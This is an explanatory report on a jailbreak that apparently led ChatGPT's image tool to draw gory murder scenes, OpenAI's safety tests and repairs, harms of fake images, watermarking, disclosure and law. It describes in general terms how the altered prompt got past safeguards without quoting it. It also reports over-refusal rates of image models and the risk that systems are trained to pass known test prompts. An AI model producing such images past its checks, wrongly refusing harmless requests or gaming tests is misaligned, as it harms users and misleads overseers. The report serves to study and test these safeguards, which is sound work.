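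The prompt check may have changed. In April, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card described special-purpose text classifiers that blocked requests before drawing began. In September, OpenAI described policy checks based on a large language model, the kind of model that powers chatbots. Such a model is better suited to recognising that two differently worded requests mean the same thing, and Mindgard had exploited a failure to do this. OpenAI may have replaced the older classifiers, added to them or just described them differently. It says the new safeguards rest on the same foundations as the old ones.

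The check that examines an uploaded picture together with the request is less relevant here. OpenAI added it to catch malicious edits, such as undressing a real person, and when a user uploads no photo, it has only the request to examine. The check might have helped more with the January fault.

Mindgard's report may have been part of the feedback that OpenAI used to retrain its safety classifier. OpenAI also reports broader monitoring during and after use, and now runs several sets of evaluations for the highest-risk categories involving minors.

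The results for violence and gore show how little can be concluded from the new model's test. The counts below are inferred from the percentages in the card.

| Result for 467 violence and gore prompts | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 Sunburst | Images 2.5 Flare |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe picture | 381 (81.6%) | 388 (83.1%) | 401 (85.9%) |
| Violating image blocked | 77 (16.5%) | 76 (16.3%) | 57 (12.2%) |
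| Violating image shown | 9 (1.93%) | 3 (0.64%) | 9 (1.93%) |

Sunburst's measured failure rate was about a third of Images 2.0's, a difference of only six pictures. With so few failures, Sunburst's true rate on prompts like these could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.9%, and the older model's from about 0.9% to 3.6%. OpenAI would need to send each model about 1,200 separate prompts to have a four-in-five chance of confirming a difference this large.

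OpenAI gave every model the same prompts, so it could compare their results prompt by prompt. To compare two models, it set aside the prompts on which both had the same outcome and tested whether the rest favoured one model more than chance would. If Sunburst had failed only where Images 2.0 had also failed, six prompts would have favoured Sunburst and none the older model. A split that uneven, in either direction, happens by chance about 3% of the time, so OpenAI would have marked the result as statistically significant. It didn't, so Sunburst must have shown a violating image for at least one prompt that Images 2.0 had handled safely.

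Flare gave safe pictures for 20 more prompts than Images 2.0 did, a statistically significant difference in OpenAI's test. But nine violating images still reached the user with each model. The checks blocked 57 of Flare's 66 violating images, a smaller share than the 77 of 86 they blocked for Images 2.0. Perhaps the pictures that Flare no longer makes were obvious violations that the checks would have caught anyway. The significant result could also be due to chance, because OpenAI made dozens of comparisons without adjusting for their number.

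The older system seems to have been weaker at blocking violence, the category that included Mindgard's bloodier pictures, than sexual content. Images 2.0 gave a safe picture for only 10.4% of the sexual prompts, but its checks then blocked nearly 98% of the violating images, compared with about 90% for violence. One likely reason is that OpenAI's rules allow a good deal of violence but very little explicit sexual material, so it is harder to tell which violent images break them.

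OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 also changed between the two cards. Across all subjects, the model showed a violating image for 1.64% of prompts in the September test, almost double the April rate. The model probably hadn't become worse, since OpenAI may have used harder prompts or graded the images differently. Either way, the two cards can't establish a trend.

It is also unclear whether the version of Images 2.0 that OpenAI used for comparison in September included the June safeguards. If it did, the test compared Images 2.0 with those safeguards to its successor, Sunburst, and did not measure the safeguards' effect. If it didn't, some of Sunburst's apparent improvement could come from safeguards that OpenAI had already added in June.

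Neither possibility would matter much unless the test included requests like Mindgard's. OpenAI groups jailbreak attempts with other material, such as religious satire and compromising fake pictures of real people. Images 2.0 produced a violating image for 2.08% of prompts in that category, compared with 1.64% for Sunburst and 1.53% for Flare. These differences weren't significant either, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for jailbreaks. It could have tested the June repair directly by including several hundred missing-photo requests, with and without hints of violence, and reporting the results separately.

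### Moving pictures

OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November. It makes images 50% faster than the previous model. It can also produce GIFs (short looping animations), so it could show an act of violence as well as its aftermath.

Animation makes the output check harder. Each frame of a GIF might be acceptable while the sequence shows an assault, so a check that judges frames one at a time could miss what a viewer would see immediately. Checking only a sample of frames would also be risky. If two frames out of 24 broke the rules and the check looked at four chosen at random, it would miss both about 69% of the time. Inspecting every frame and then the whole sequence would be safer, but it would use up some of the time OpenAI had just saved by making the model faster.

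## How much harm such pictures do

Some violating images will probably always get past OpenAI's checks, and the harm they do depends on who sees them and how people use them. An unpleasant surprise for one user is a fairly small harm. A picture that puts a real person in a sexual scene, or convinces the police of a crime that never happened, can do far more damage. Most of the documented damage of that kind did not come from anything like Mindgard's prompt, and many of the pictures would have passed a check for gore.

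### People who see the pictures

A user who sends a joke and gets a realistic corpse has a reasonable complaint, especially if they have survived an assault or lost someone to violence. Nobody has published a count of how many people this happened to. The known images from the unaltered joke were mostly grotesque rather than realistic.

The sceptics' case is strongest on the question of harm. Mindgard's pictures showed invented people, and a search engine can find photographs of real ones. Few users would hit on the altered prompt by chance, and anyone who copied it from social media would probably expect something nasty. But OpenAI's users make 4 billion images a week, so even a very rare fault can affect a fair number of people. At an invented rate of one unwanted gory picture in every 10 million images, about 400 people a week would get one. Almost no one else would notice, but there would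 still be a steady trickle of complaints.

Testers see much more of this material than users do. Nightingale wrote that the pictures had left him "shaken, and in tears", a phrase CARE (2026) also quotes. Some readers replied that a person so easily upset should not test AI for a living, which seems harsh because distress is a known risk of such work. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit in which American moderators said that reviewing disturbing posts had damaged their mental health. Testers can at least choose when to stop, but they also keep adjusting a prompt to find out how bad the results can get, so they see the worst of them.

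Testers could view fewer of these pictures by letting software sort them first and looking only at the doubtful cases. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) used three AI models to score thousands of pictures from 11 image generators, then had people rate 300 of them as a check. The models and the people ranked the pictures very similarly, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement). Most of those pictures were harmful because of how someone could use them, not because they were gory, so the agreement might be weaker for pictures like Mindgard's.

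### People whose faces appear in them

The harm would be much greater if someone added a real person's face to a crime scene, as Mindgard's researchers did with nude images in their earlier test. That person can suffer even if every viewer knows the picture is fake.

The best evidence of this harm concerns sexual images made with Grok. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the findings of Canada's privacy commissioner, who concluded in June that the companies behind X and Grok had not obtained valid consent to use people's personal information in sexualised deepfakes. The commissioner cited news estimates of about 1.8 million sexualised images since 29 December 2025, and of more than 6,000 an hour by 8 January, but declined to settle on a figure. According to Malwarebytes, the nonprofit AI Forensics examined 20,000 images and found explicit material in 53%.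 Women appeared in 81% of the explicit images and children in 2%.

Individual cases can be serious. Bureau of AI's *Vero Beach man charged with 88 counts for allegedly using AI* reports that a man in Vero Beach, Florida, faces 88 charges over altered sexual images of six women. Police say he made some of the images from photos on social media. The report does not name the tool he allegedly used.

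None of this shows that the missing-photo prompt put real people in violent scenes. Garraghan thinks someone could adapt it to do so, but Mindgard has not published an example. The demonstrated danger comes from people uploading a photo of someone and asking for a particular edit. Checking uploaded photos addresses that more directly than blocking one viral joke.

### Fakes passed off as real

Two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney on 14 December 2025. Arsen Ostrovsky, a lawyer, survived with a head wound. Within days, a picture spread online that seemed to show him smiling while a make-up artist applied fake blood, and people shared it as proof that the attack was staged. The picture had more than 41,000 likes on X when the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact examined it. *Fake AI image of Bondi Beach victim having blood applied circulates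 online* (2025) reports that Google's image search detected an invisible watermark from Google's AI tools, and that the picture also had a malformed ear and garbled lettering.

Ostrovsky wrote that he saw the images while staff were preparing him for surgery. He still had bullet fragments in his head at the time, according to 1News' *'Millimetres from death'* (2025). The fake was used to make real violence look invented, the opposite of what people usually fear from a false crime scene. AAP FactCheck's *Fake news pages share AI image of wounded Bondi cop* established that Facebook pages run from Vietnam also shared an AI picture of a wounded Bondi police officer, apparently to attract traffic. That picture carried a watermark too.

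Immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in Minneapolis in January 2026. Video showed a phone in his hand, but a sharper image that spread online seemed to show a gun. The image also showed an officer with no head. Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, traced the image to Google's Gemini through its watermark and suggested that someone had asked an AI tool to "enhance" a blurred frame.

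An AI-enhanced image of the shooting, which also showed a headless agent, still reached the US Senate. Senator Dick Durbin displayed it during a speech condemning the killing, and his office later said staff had not realised it had been edited, according to the AFP report in The Peninsula's *'Misrepresent reality'* (2026). As in the missing-photo joke, a person asked for a clearer version of a photograph and the system made up what was missing.

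Police have dealt with several fake pictures, most of them not gory. In October 2025, a woman in St Petersburg, Florida, allegedly gave officers a picture of a homeless man while falsely reporting a break-in and rape. According to The Independent, police wrote that ChatGPT had generated the picture. The AI Incident Database records that they found it in a deleted folder dated before the alleged attack. Planas (2026) reported in *North Bethesda woman to pay $1K to police for AI prank* that a Maryland woman agreed to pay police $1,000 to have charges dismissed after officers responded to her AI picture of a man on her couch.

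Others tried to deceive the police about officers' own conduct. A man in New York State said ice from a patrol car had damaged his vehicle and supplied a photo with a Meta AI watermark, according to *Man Accused of Using AI to Try to Scam N.Y. Police Department* (2026). *Fla. Man Arrested for Using AI Video to Fake Crime Involving Deputy* (2026) reports that surveillance footage disproved an AI video of a crime near a sheriff's patrol car in Florida.

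As a joke, detectives in Spokane, Washington, made a picture of a real undercover officer holding an injured dachshund, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1597*. A supervisor reportedly mistook it for a photograph, the department sent it to the press, and a newspaper printed a cropped version before learning it was fake. In Florida, a couple lost $1,900 to callers who posed as police officers, sent them a fake picture of their missing puppy at a vet's and asked for money for emergency surgery, according to Caplin News' *Scammers use AI photo of missing dog*.

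Insurers report the same kind of fraud. The British insurer Aviva is finding more claims that rely on AI-made accident scenes and pictures of damage, mainly for cars, according to Insurance Business' *Aviva detects record £233 million in fraud*. The £233 million covers all kinds of fraud, so it does not measure the cost of fake pictures. In its own statement, Aviva (2026) mentions AI-generated documents but no false injuries.

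The court cases have even less to do with murder scenes. *Deepfake Photos Admitted* (Berman, 2026) describes a Kentucky custody dispute in which a judge admitted a mother's picture of a prescription bottle as evidence of a child's visit to a clinic. The father then showed that neither the clinic nor the pharmacy had any record of it. The mother admitted lying, and the judge sentenced her to 45 days in jail. In a rental dispute, a judge in Hubei, China, rejected AI-made photos that still had visible watermarks, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Submitted in Chinese Court Case* (2025). The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* describes a third case, in which a judge recognised that video testimony was a deepfake.

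Investigators traced only the picture of the homeless man to ChatGPT, and it showed an invented attacker, not a killing or a wound. So the cases documented here include no ChatGPT murder scene that fooled the public, the police, an insurer or a court. Such cases may still exist, because a successful fake would not appear in any list. Wu and colleagues point out that no one can tell from public reports how often people misuse current image models.

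The cases suggest that a fake picture is useful to a liar because it supports a particular story, not because it is gory. It might show a man on a specific couch or a dent in a specific car. The altered prompt is poorly suited to this because it produces a stranger in a random room. A forger would do better to describe the scene directly, and ChatGPT may well comply if the scene contains no blood.

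Zhu and colleagues tested that weakness with 669 requests for pictures that could help someone deceive or hurt people, including fabricated evidence. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused more often than any of the other ten models, but it refused only 5.38% of the requests, or about 36. Of the pictures it made, 94.62% scored above four out of five for how fully they carried out the harmful request. GPT Image 2 appears to be the developers' name for the model behind Images 2.0. ChatGPT's own checks might have stopped more of the requests.

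Existing programs for detecting unsafe images caught only 1.6% to 44% of such pictures. A large AI model with a general safety policy caught 62.6%, and 90.8% when the researchers made it consider separately what a picture could be used for. Neither version wrongly flagged any of 200 harmless pictures, though the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 1.5%.

A generated murder scene is in one respect worse than a real one from a search engine. If someone passes off an old photograph as a new crime, a reverse image search may turn up the original, but a new AI picture has no original to find. OpenAI acknowledges in its September card that the greater realism of Images 2.5 could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places and events.

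### How OpenAI marks its images

OpenAI attaches two invisible signals to each picture. The first is a signed record in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored alongside the image. It follows C2PA, a standard that camera makers and news organisations also use, and it can include which tool made the file and how someone edited it. The second is SynthID, a Google DeepMind watermark that slightly changes the picture itself.

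The metadata contains more information than the watermark but is easier to lose. OpenAI writes in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it can be removed by uploading, downloading or resizing a file, changing its format, or taking a screenshot. That covers most of what happens to a picture on social media. The watermark should survive screenshots, resizing and compression, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*, but enough editing can still degrade it.

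OpenAI announced the SynthID watermark on 19 May 2026, after Mindgard's first tests in early May, so pictures from those tests may lack it. In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced a public tool for checking files. The tool now handles images, audio and PDFs, according to OpenAI, and it checks only for OpenAI's own signals.

A positive result is strong evidence that the picture came from OpenAI's tools, because OpenAI describes errors as rare. A negative result is much weaker evidence that it did not. Suppose a picture is equally likely to be a real photograph or the work of ChatGPT, and 80% of ChatGPT's pictures still have a readable signal when someone checks them. If the tool finds nothing, the chance that ChatGPT made the picture falls from 50% to about 17%. The picture might also have come from a third source, such as a model run on a home computer that adds no watermark.

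Even a positive result does not show whether the pictured event happened. Google told Full Fact that its watermark does not show whether an image is wholly invented or a real one that someone has edited. A witness who brightens a genuine photo of an attack with an AI tool could give doubters a reason to dismiss it. A label also may not prevent a false alarm. Wu and colleagues describe a case in which the authorities detained the person who published a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, even though the video carried an AI label.

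The marks help someone shown a fake crime scene only after that person becomes suspicious and finds the right tool. Asking a chatbot is no substitute, since both Grok and ChatGPT assured people that the Bondi picture was not AI-made, according to Gizmodo's *AI Image Falsely Suggests Bondi Beach Terror Attack Was Staged*. Watermarks exposed the Bondi and Minneapolis pictures, but only after thousands of people had seen them. Police and courts more often relied on ordinary evidence, such as pharmacy records or a security camera, which works whichever company's model made the fake.

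### What stricter checks cost

The best measurements of wrongful refusal are from 2025 and cover older models. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems with prompts written to sound dangerous but be harmless, and with a harmful version of each. The table shows the results for violence.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1.5% | 18.5% |
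| DALL·E 3, developers' service | 15.0% | 64.0% |
| Imagen 3 | 32.5% | 69.0% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 34.0% | 77.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 86.5% | 97.0% |

Every system that was safer also refused more harmless requests. The two versions of DALL·E 3 are the most useful comparison, because they probably used the same image model with different levels of strictness. The version in ChatGPT handled 13 more of every 100 harmful prompts safely than the other version did, but it also refused 19 more of every 100 harmless ones. If harmless violent requests outnumber harmful ones by ten to one, the stricter version wrongly refuses about 15 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops.

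Those rates overstate the trouble for ordinary users because Cheng and colleagues selected hard cases, keeping prompts that another model had often refused. On illegal activities, ChatGPT refused a larger share of the harmless prompts (74%) than of the harmful ones (67%). For example, it declined to design a video game scene about heroin smuggling but drew smugglers planning their routes in a warehouse.

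There are few newer figures, and none cover violence. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a study of stereotypes, reports that GPT Image 2 failed to return a picture for only 0.3% of requests, compared with 21.2% for Google's Nano Banana 2. OpenAI appears to refuse harmless requests much less often than it used to, at least on that subject. But *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for interactive storytelling, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital. OpenAI's September card doesn't give a rate of wrongful refusals for violence or any other subject.

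How much harm a refusal does depends on the job. A strict check on uploads could stop reporters from using ChatGPT to blur a wound or hide a face in a real photograph, and historians from using it to repair war photographs. After the Minneapolis case, though, historians should hesitate to let an image model fill in missing parts, because adding a weapon that was never there would harm the historical record more than a refusal would.

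Doctors and trainers have a stronger claim to such pictures, since an invented injury can stand in for a real patient's. AI pictures can also convince professionals. In a study that Wu and colleagues describe, 17 radiologists who knew that some of the X-rays were synthetic told ChatGPT's from real ones with only 75% accuracy. Many lessons could use stage make-up or medical drawings instead.

For horror artists, who want the gore itself, much depends on whether the system accepts their stated purpose. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* reports that some refused requests went through on a second try and others only after testers said the content was fictional. Retrying or adding that statement is a small inconvenience for a novelist, but it is just as easy for someone who wants a fake murder scene.

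## Who should find such faults and check the repair

OpenAI has to balance missed pictures against wrongful refusals, but in this case outsiders had to point out that some pictures were getting through. When Mindgard reported the problem in May, it received an automatic reply, and OpenAI may have added a block without announcing it. The BBC's questions in June led OpenAI to add and announce safeguards. SpaceXAI seems to have handled the Grok report no better. It sent an automatic reply on 12 June, and the timeline Mindgard published 32 days later lists no further answer.

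A person who reports a fault and gets only an automatic reply can't tell whether anyone is working on it, even if someone has read the report. This makes going to a journalist more attractive.

### Where a report can go

A user who gets a disturbing picture can press the thumbs-down button under the message and choose "Safety or Legal concern", according to OpenAI's help pages. Users can also report possible rule violations and illegal material through OpenAI's *Report Content* form. OpenAI has another form for feedback on its chat models, where it asks for examples that fell short of expectations. People who send one agree that the company may use it for training and evaluation. These forms suit someone with a single bad picture, but a tester who has found a way to make many of them needs to discuss variants with an engineer.

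The forms may not lead to an answer either. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave the result of one test in its title, *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. With a sample this small, the true reply rate could be as high as about 25%. OpenAI may also act on a report without answering it.

OpenAI promises more to people who find ordinary security flaws. OpenAI (2025) describes how it treats these finders in its policy on CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public catalogue that companies and researchers share. It aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, then investigates, passes on noteworthy progress and gives credit on request. In return, it asks the finder to keep the details private until a fix is ready and then to agree with OpenAI on a publication date.

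The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around content rules, which OpenAI asks people to report through "dedicated channels". Even if the policy had applied, the automatic reply Mindgard received might have satisfied the three-day promise, but Mindgard did not get the investigation, the updates or the agreed date.

In 2023, OpenAI launched a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws. The scheme did not pay for problems with the content of a model's answers unless they also affected security. According to TechTarget, OpenAI's reason was that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs". Fortune (2023) reported that participants had to keep details confidential until OpenAI's security team authorised their release, and that OpenAI pledged to validate reports promptly.

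A jailbreak repair is often harder to check than a repair to an ordinary software flaw. For an ordinary flaw, a researcher might supply a file that crashes a program. An engineer changes the code, and both can open the file again to see whether the program still crashes. The patch may be incomplete, but they agree on what it has to stop. Mindgard's altered prompt was one of an unknown number of wordings with the same effect, and ChatGPT could answer the same wording differently each time. OpenAI can also change ChatGPT on its own servers without giving outsiders a version number to check.

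In March 2026, about two months before Mindgard's report, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty. It covers, for example, hidden text that hijacks an AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are again out of scope, and OpenAI gives the example of one that yields only rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. Mindgard's critics made a similar point about gore.

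Mindgard might have been able to use an exception in OpenAI's rules. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". ChatGPT's tendency to restore photos that nobody attached has such a remedy, because engineers can train it to ask for the photo and then measure how often it does. Even with the same pictures attached, a report on this problem would have fitted OpenAI's rules better than a report on the image model's tendency to draw murder victims, which has no such remedy.

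OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks. In July, it doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The maximum for an ordinary security flaw is $100,000, according to DIGIT. Applicants for the biology reward have to defeat a biosafety challenge that OpenAI set in advance, and those it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. The scheme suggests that a company can define what counts as a jailbreak when it thinks the danger justifies the effort. A challenge for missing photos would need a set of requests and a written definition of failure, and the reward could be much smaller.

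### Whether to publish

OpenAI announced its repair only after a BBC journalist called, which supports the case for publicity. But the joke had spread widely in early June, so OpenAI had another reason to act that month, and the call may only have sped up work already under way. Publicity also helped users learn that a photo joke could end badly, and it gave other companies a reason to test their own products.

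The argument against publishing a jailbreak is that it is easy to copy. Exploiting a software flaw often takes skill, but anyone can try a prompt. Publication also does less to protect ChatGPT users than people who run the affected software themselves. Someone who learns of a flaw in a home router can update or unplug it, while a ChatGPT user has to wait for OpenAI to fix the fault. But that fix then reaches everyone at once and leaves no outdated copies in use.

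A finder can reveal that a fault exists without revealing how to exploit it. The BBC did this by not disclosing what the researchers typed, according to Capital FM's copy of the report. Malwarebytes chose not to link to Mindgard's post, partly because the pictures might distress readers and partly because OpenAI had apparently not responded when the post appeared. OpenAI had answered the BBC by 1 July, so the second reason was then out of date, but caution was still sensible because Mindgard was finding variants that worked.

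Secrecy also prevents outsiders from determining whether the altered prompt invited violence, because they can't see its wording. Mindgard could have reduced the problem by publishing its counts, which would not have helped anyone repeat the trick. It could also have given the full set of prompts to a few outside testers in confidence.

Mindgard published the January fault 22 days after reporting it, which is quick by the standards of software security. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a maker 90 days to fix one. A long delay makes most sense when the maker is in contact and needs time to prepare an update, and Mindgard had no such contact with OpenAI over the May fault.

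OpenAI claims the same freedom for itself. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that its staff and AI systems find in other companies' software. OpenAI first reports these flaws privately and usually waits for the maker's consent before publishing, but it sets no fixed timetable. It may publish without consent if the maker does not respond or has not acted "with appropriate diligence". The policy concerns ordinary software flaws, so it does not bind OpenAI in a case like Mindgard's. Still, OpenAI has weak grounds to object when a tester publishes after getting no response, because it reserves the right to do the same.

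Deciding when to publish is harder when a fault affects several products. Mindgard says the prompt works on other models, but the timeline in its July post records only the report to SpaceXAI. Even after OpenAI has dealt with the prompt, publishing it could expose the users of a company that has not. Software researchers face this problem when many products share code, and they usually try to warn all the makers before publishing. An image jailbreak has no shared code to trace, so the finder has to test products to learn which ones it affects.

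### Who can check a fix

OpenAI is best placed to check its own repair because it can reuse the method of its April test. But it also chooses the prompts, grades the pictures and decides what to publish, and it has not published a test of the June safeguards.

Paid testers such as Mindgard have more practice at finding variants. But their contracts often keep the results private, and a testing firm benefits when a public repair fails. OpenAI could hire a tester that had no part in the original report and agree beforehand to publish the result, good or bad.

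The AI Security Institute has no product to sell, but it depends on the companies' cooperation because it has no legal power to demand access. The government has directed it towards dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse, so pictures of invented murder victims would probably be a low priority. It could help most by publishing a method that other people could use to test repairs.

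Whoever checks the repair should define success before starting. Suppose OpenAI and a tester agreed on 100 rewordings of the altered prompt and tried each one 30 times. If none of the 3,000 tries produced a violating image, the average rate across those wordings would very probably be below 0.1%. But 30 clean tries of a single wording show only that it works less than about 10% of the time. If a wording worked slightly less often than that, a user who found it could still expect a violating image after a dozen or so tries. The tester should therefore use some of the tries to cover many wordings and the rest to repeat the most suspicious ones.

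Outsiders can also repeat a test without the maker's help, but OpenAI bans unsolicited safety testing, so a charity or university that sends hundreds of awkward requests could lose its account. Makers also sometimes reject the results. When Full Fact tested several chatbots on false claims, one objection was that it had used a connection meant for software developers rather than ordinary ChatGPT. Google said that the Gemini models tested were out of date and that its own retest on the Gemini website had gone well. These objections are reasonable, but Full Fact replied that outsiders can't tell which version people are using in the apps. Companies could solve this by showing version numbers for the model and its safeguards.

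### The election-picture tests

One example of a public retest comes from the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute. Between February and August 2026, its researchers tested whether popular AI tools would help spread false claims about American elections. Abdiaziz Ahmed (2026) describes the study and an October rerun in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*.

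They first asked six chatbots about false claims taken from the profiles and posts of election deniers. All six declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure, though they made some factual errors. The researchers then asked for false images, video and audio, and every tool they tested produced something convincing. The results included a person stuffing a stack of postal ballots into a drop box and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters.

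In October, the researchers sent the same image prompts to six image generators again. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, report that only one company showed real improvement, and Ahmed's article makes clear that it was OpenAI. Two others made convincing fakes easier to create, and the remaining three changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). The main changes were these:

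| Tool and request | First test | October |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, election fraud pictures | Occasional realistic fakes | Cartoon-style illustrations |
| ChatGPT fast version, fake government memo | Removed a "fictional" watermark on request | Drew a cartoon of the memo |
| ChatGPT slower version, same memo | Offered only a watermarked memo | Refused |
| Gemini, election pictures | Visible watermark | More realistic, with only an invisible watermark |
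| Meta AI, fake executive order on postal voting | Refused | Produced it, with some garbled text |

Repeating the prompts showed that Meta AI produced a fake order in October after refusing to in April. Comparing ChatGPT's two speeds is also useful, because a company can repair one version of a product and overlook another. Anyone retesting the missing-photo prompt should try both.

The study found a weakness that a test of any one product would miss. When the researchers asked Runway's image tool for a picture of someone tampering with ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary letters instead. They then uploaded that picture to Gemini and asked it to add the ballots, which it did. A person could try something similar with violence, by getting a mild scene from one tool and asking another to make it more graphic.

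The October result is good news for OpenAI and came from people with no stake in the company, but it covers only election fakes. OpenAI did much worse in a different test the same month. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new image generator made false pictures of midterm candidates in 80% of cases. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, focused on candidates, while Ahmed's examples concern ballots and official documents. OpenAI may have strengthened its safeguards for pictures of ballots and documents but not for pictures of candidates.

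The main danger of a fixed test is that a company that knows the prompts can train its product to pass them without improving it much elsewhere. A tester can guard against this by publishing half of the prompts and keeping the other half secret. If a new version improves on both halves, the repair is probably general, but if it improves only on the published half, the company probably trained it to pass those prompts.

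Ahmed mostly compares examples, which shows what changed but not how often. In an earlier study, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) tried 40 prompts about the 2024 presidential election on Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Image Creator, and found that the tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases. The Center published its prompts, so anyone can repeat the test, but 40 prompts is few for judging a single tool. If a tool failed on 16 of the 40 at first, it would have to fail on seven or fewer in a repeat test before chance became an unlikely explanation for the drop, treating the two rounds as separate samples.

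A group without much money could do the same for the missing-photo prompt. The grading would be harder, because graders would have to look at the pictures, and deciding whether one counts as extreme gore is harder than recognising a fake government memo.

### What the law covers

The law is little help to these checkers with Mindgard's pictures, because most of the relevant rules in Britain, the European Union and the United States protect real people and children, and the pictures show invented adults.

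British law comes closest to covering such images. Section 63 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 makes it a crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess an extreme pornographic image. The image must look as if it was made for sexual arousal, and it must show certain acts, such as one that threatens a person's life, in an explicit and realistic way. The person need not exist if a reasonable viewer would think they were real. Some realistic pictures of sexual violence could therefore be illegal, but the offence does not cover a picture of a corpse with no sexual purpose. People with a legitimate reason to possess an extreme pornographic image have a defence, which matters to anyone who tests image models.

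The Online Safety Act 2023 requires companies to protect children on their services from realistic depictions of serious violence and graphic injury, which can include pictures of invented victims. It gives adults no equivalent protection from violent pictures that are legal. Parliament wrote the Act for search engines and services where users share material, and a chatbot making a picture for one person fits neither description neatly. In February 2026 ministers promised to extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots, but that would affect a violent picture only if it was already illegal. Other British laws cover fake sexual images of real adults made without consent, and indecent images of children, whether or not the child exists.

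The EU's AI Act does not ban violent pictures of invented adults, but it requires makers to mark AI-generated images in a form that software can read, whatever the images show. A separate duty to tell viewers that a picture is artificial applies to deepfakes. The Act defines these as resembling existing people, objects, places or events, so a picture of an invented woman in an invented room may not qualify. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also test them for large-scale risks and report serious incidents, such as deaths or serious damage to health. One shocking picture would rarely meet that standard. The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise sharing sexually explicit fakes, but only those of real people. A ban on tools that make such fakes, which EU lawmakers took up in 2026, also concerns identifiable people and children.

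American law is the most permissive. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to treat violent material as obscene, because obscenity concerns sexual content. A gory picture of an invented adult is therefore generally protected speech. A sexual picture could still be obscene, but prosecutors would have to meet a demanding test, which includes proving that the picture lacks serious artistic or other value. The Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images of identifiable people, including AI fakes. Federal law also bans obscene images of invented children.

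California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in 2026, requires large AI companies to attach information about an image's origin and to offer the public free detection tools. The law covers a murder scene like any other image, but it regulates labeling, not content. The labels do little if nobody reads them, and Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, reports that most chatbots do not look for them.

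No regulator appears to have acted publicly on Mindgard's finding. In its statement to the BBC, the British technology department mentioned no investigation or breach of the law. Canada's privacy commissioner could act over Grok's sexual images because they used the personal information of real people. Nobody can bring a similar privacy complaint on behalf of the woman in ChatGPT's crime-scene image unless someone finds the photographs her image came from.
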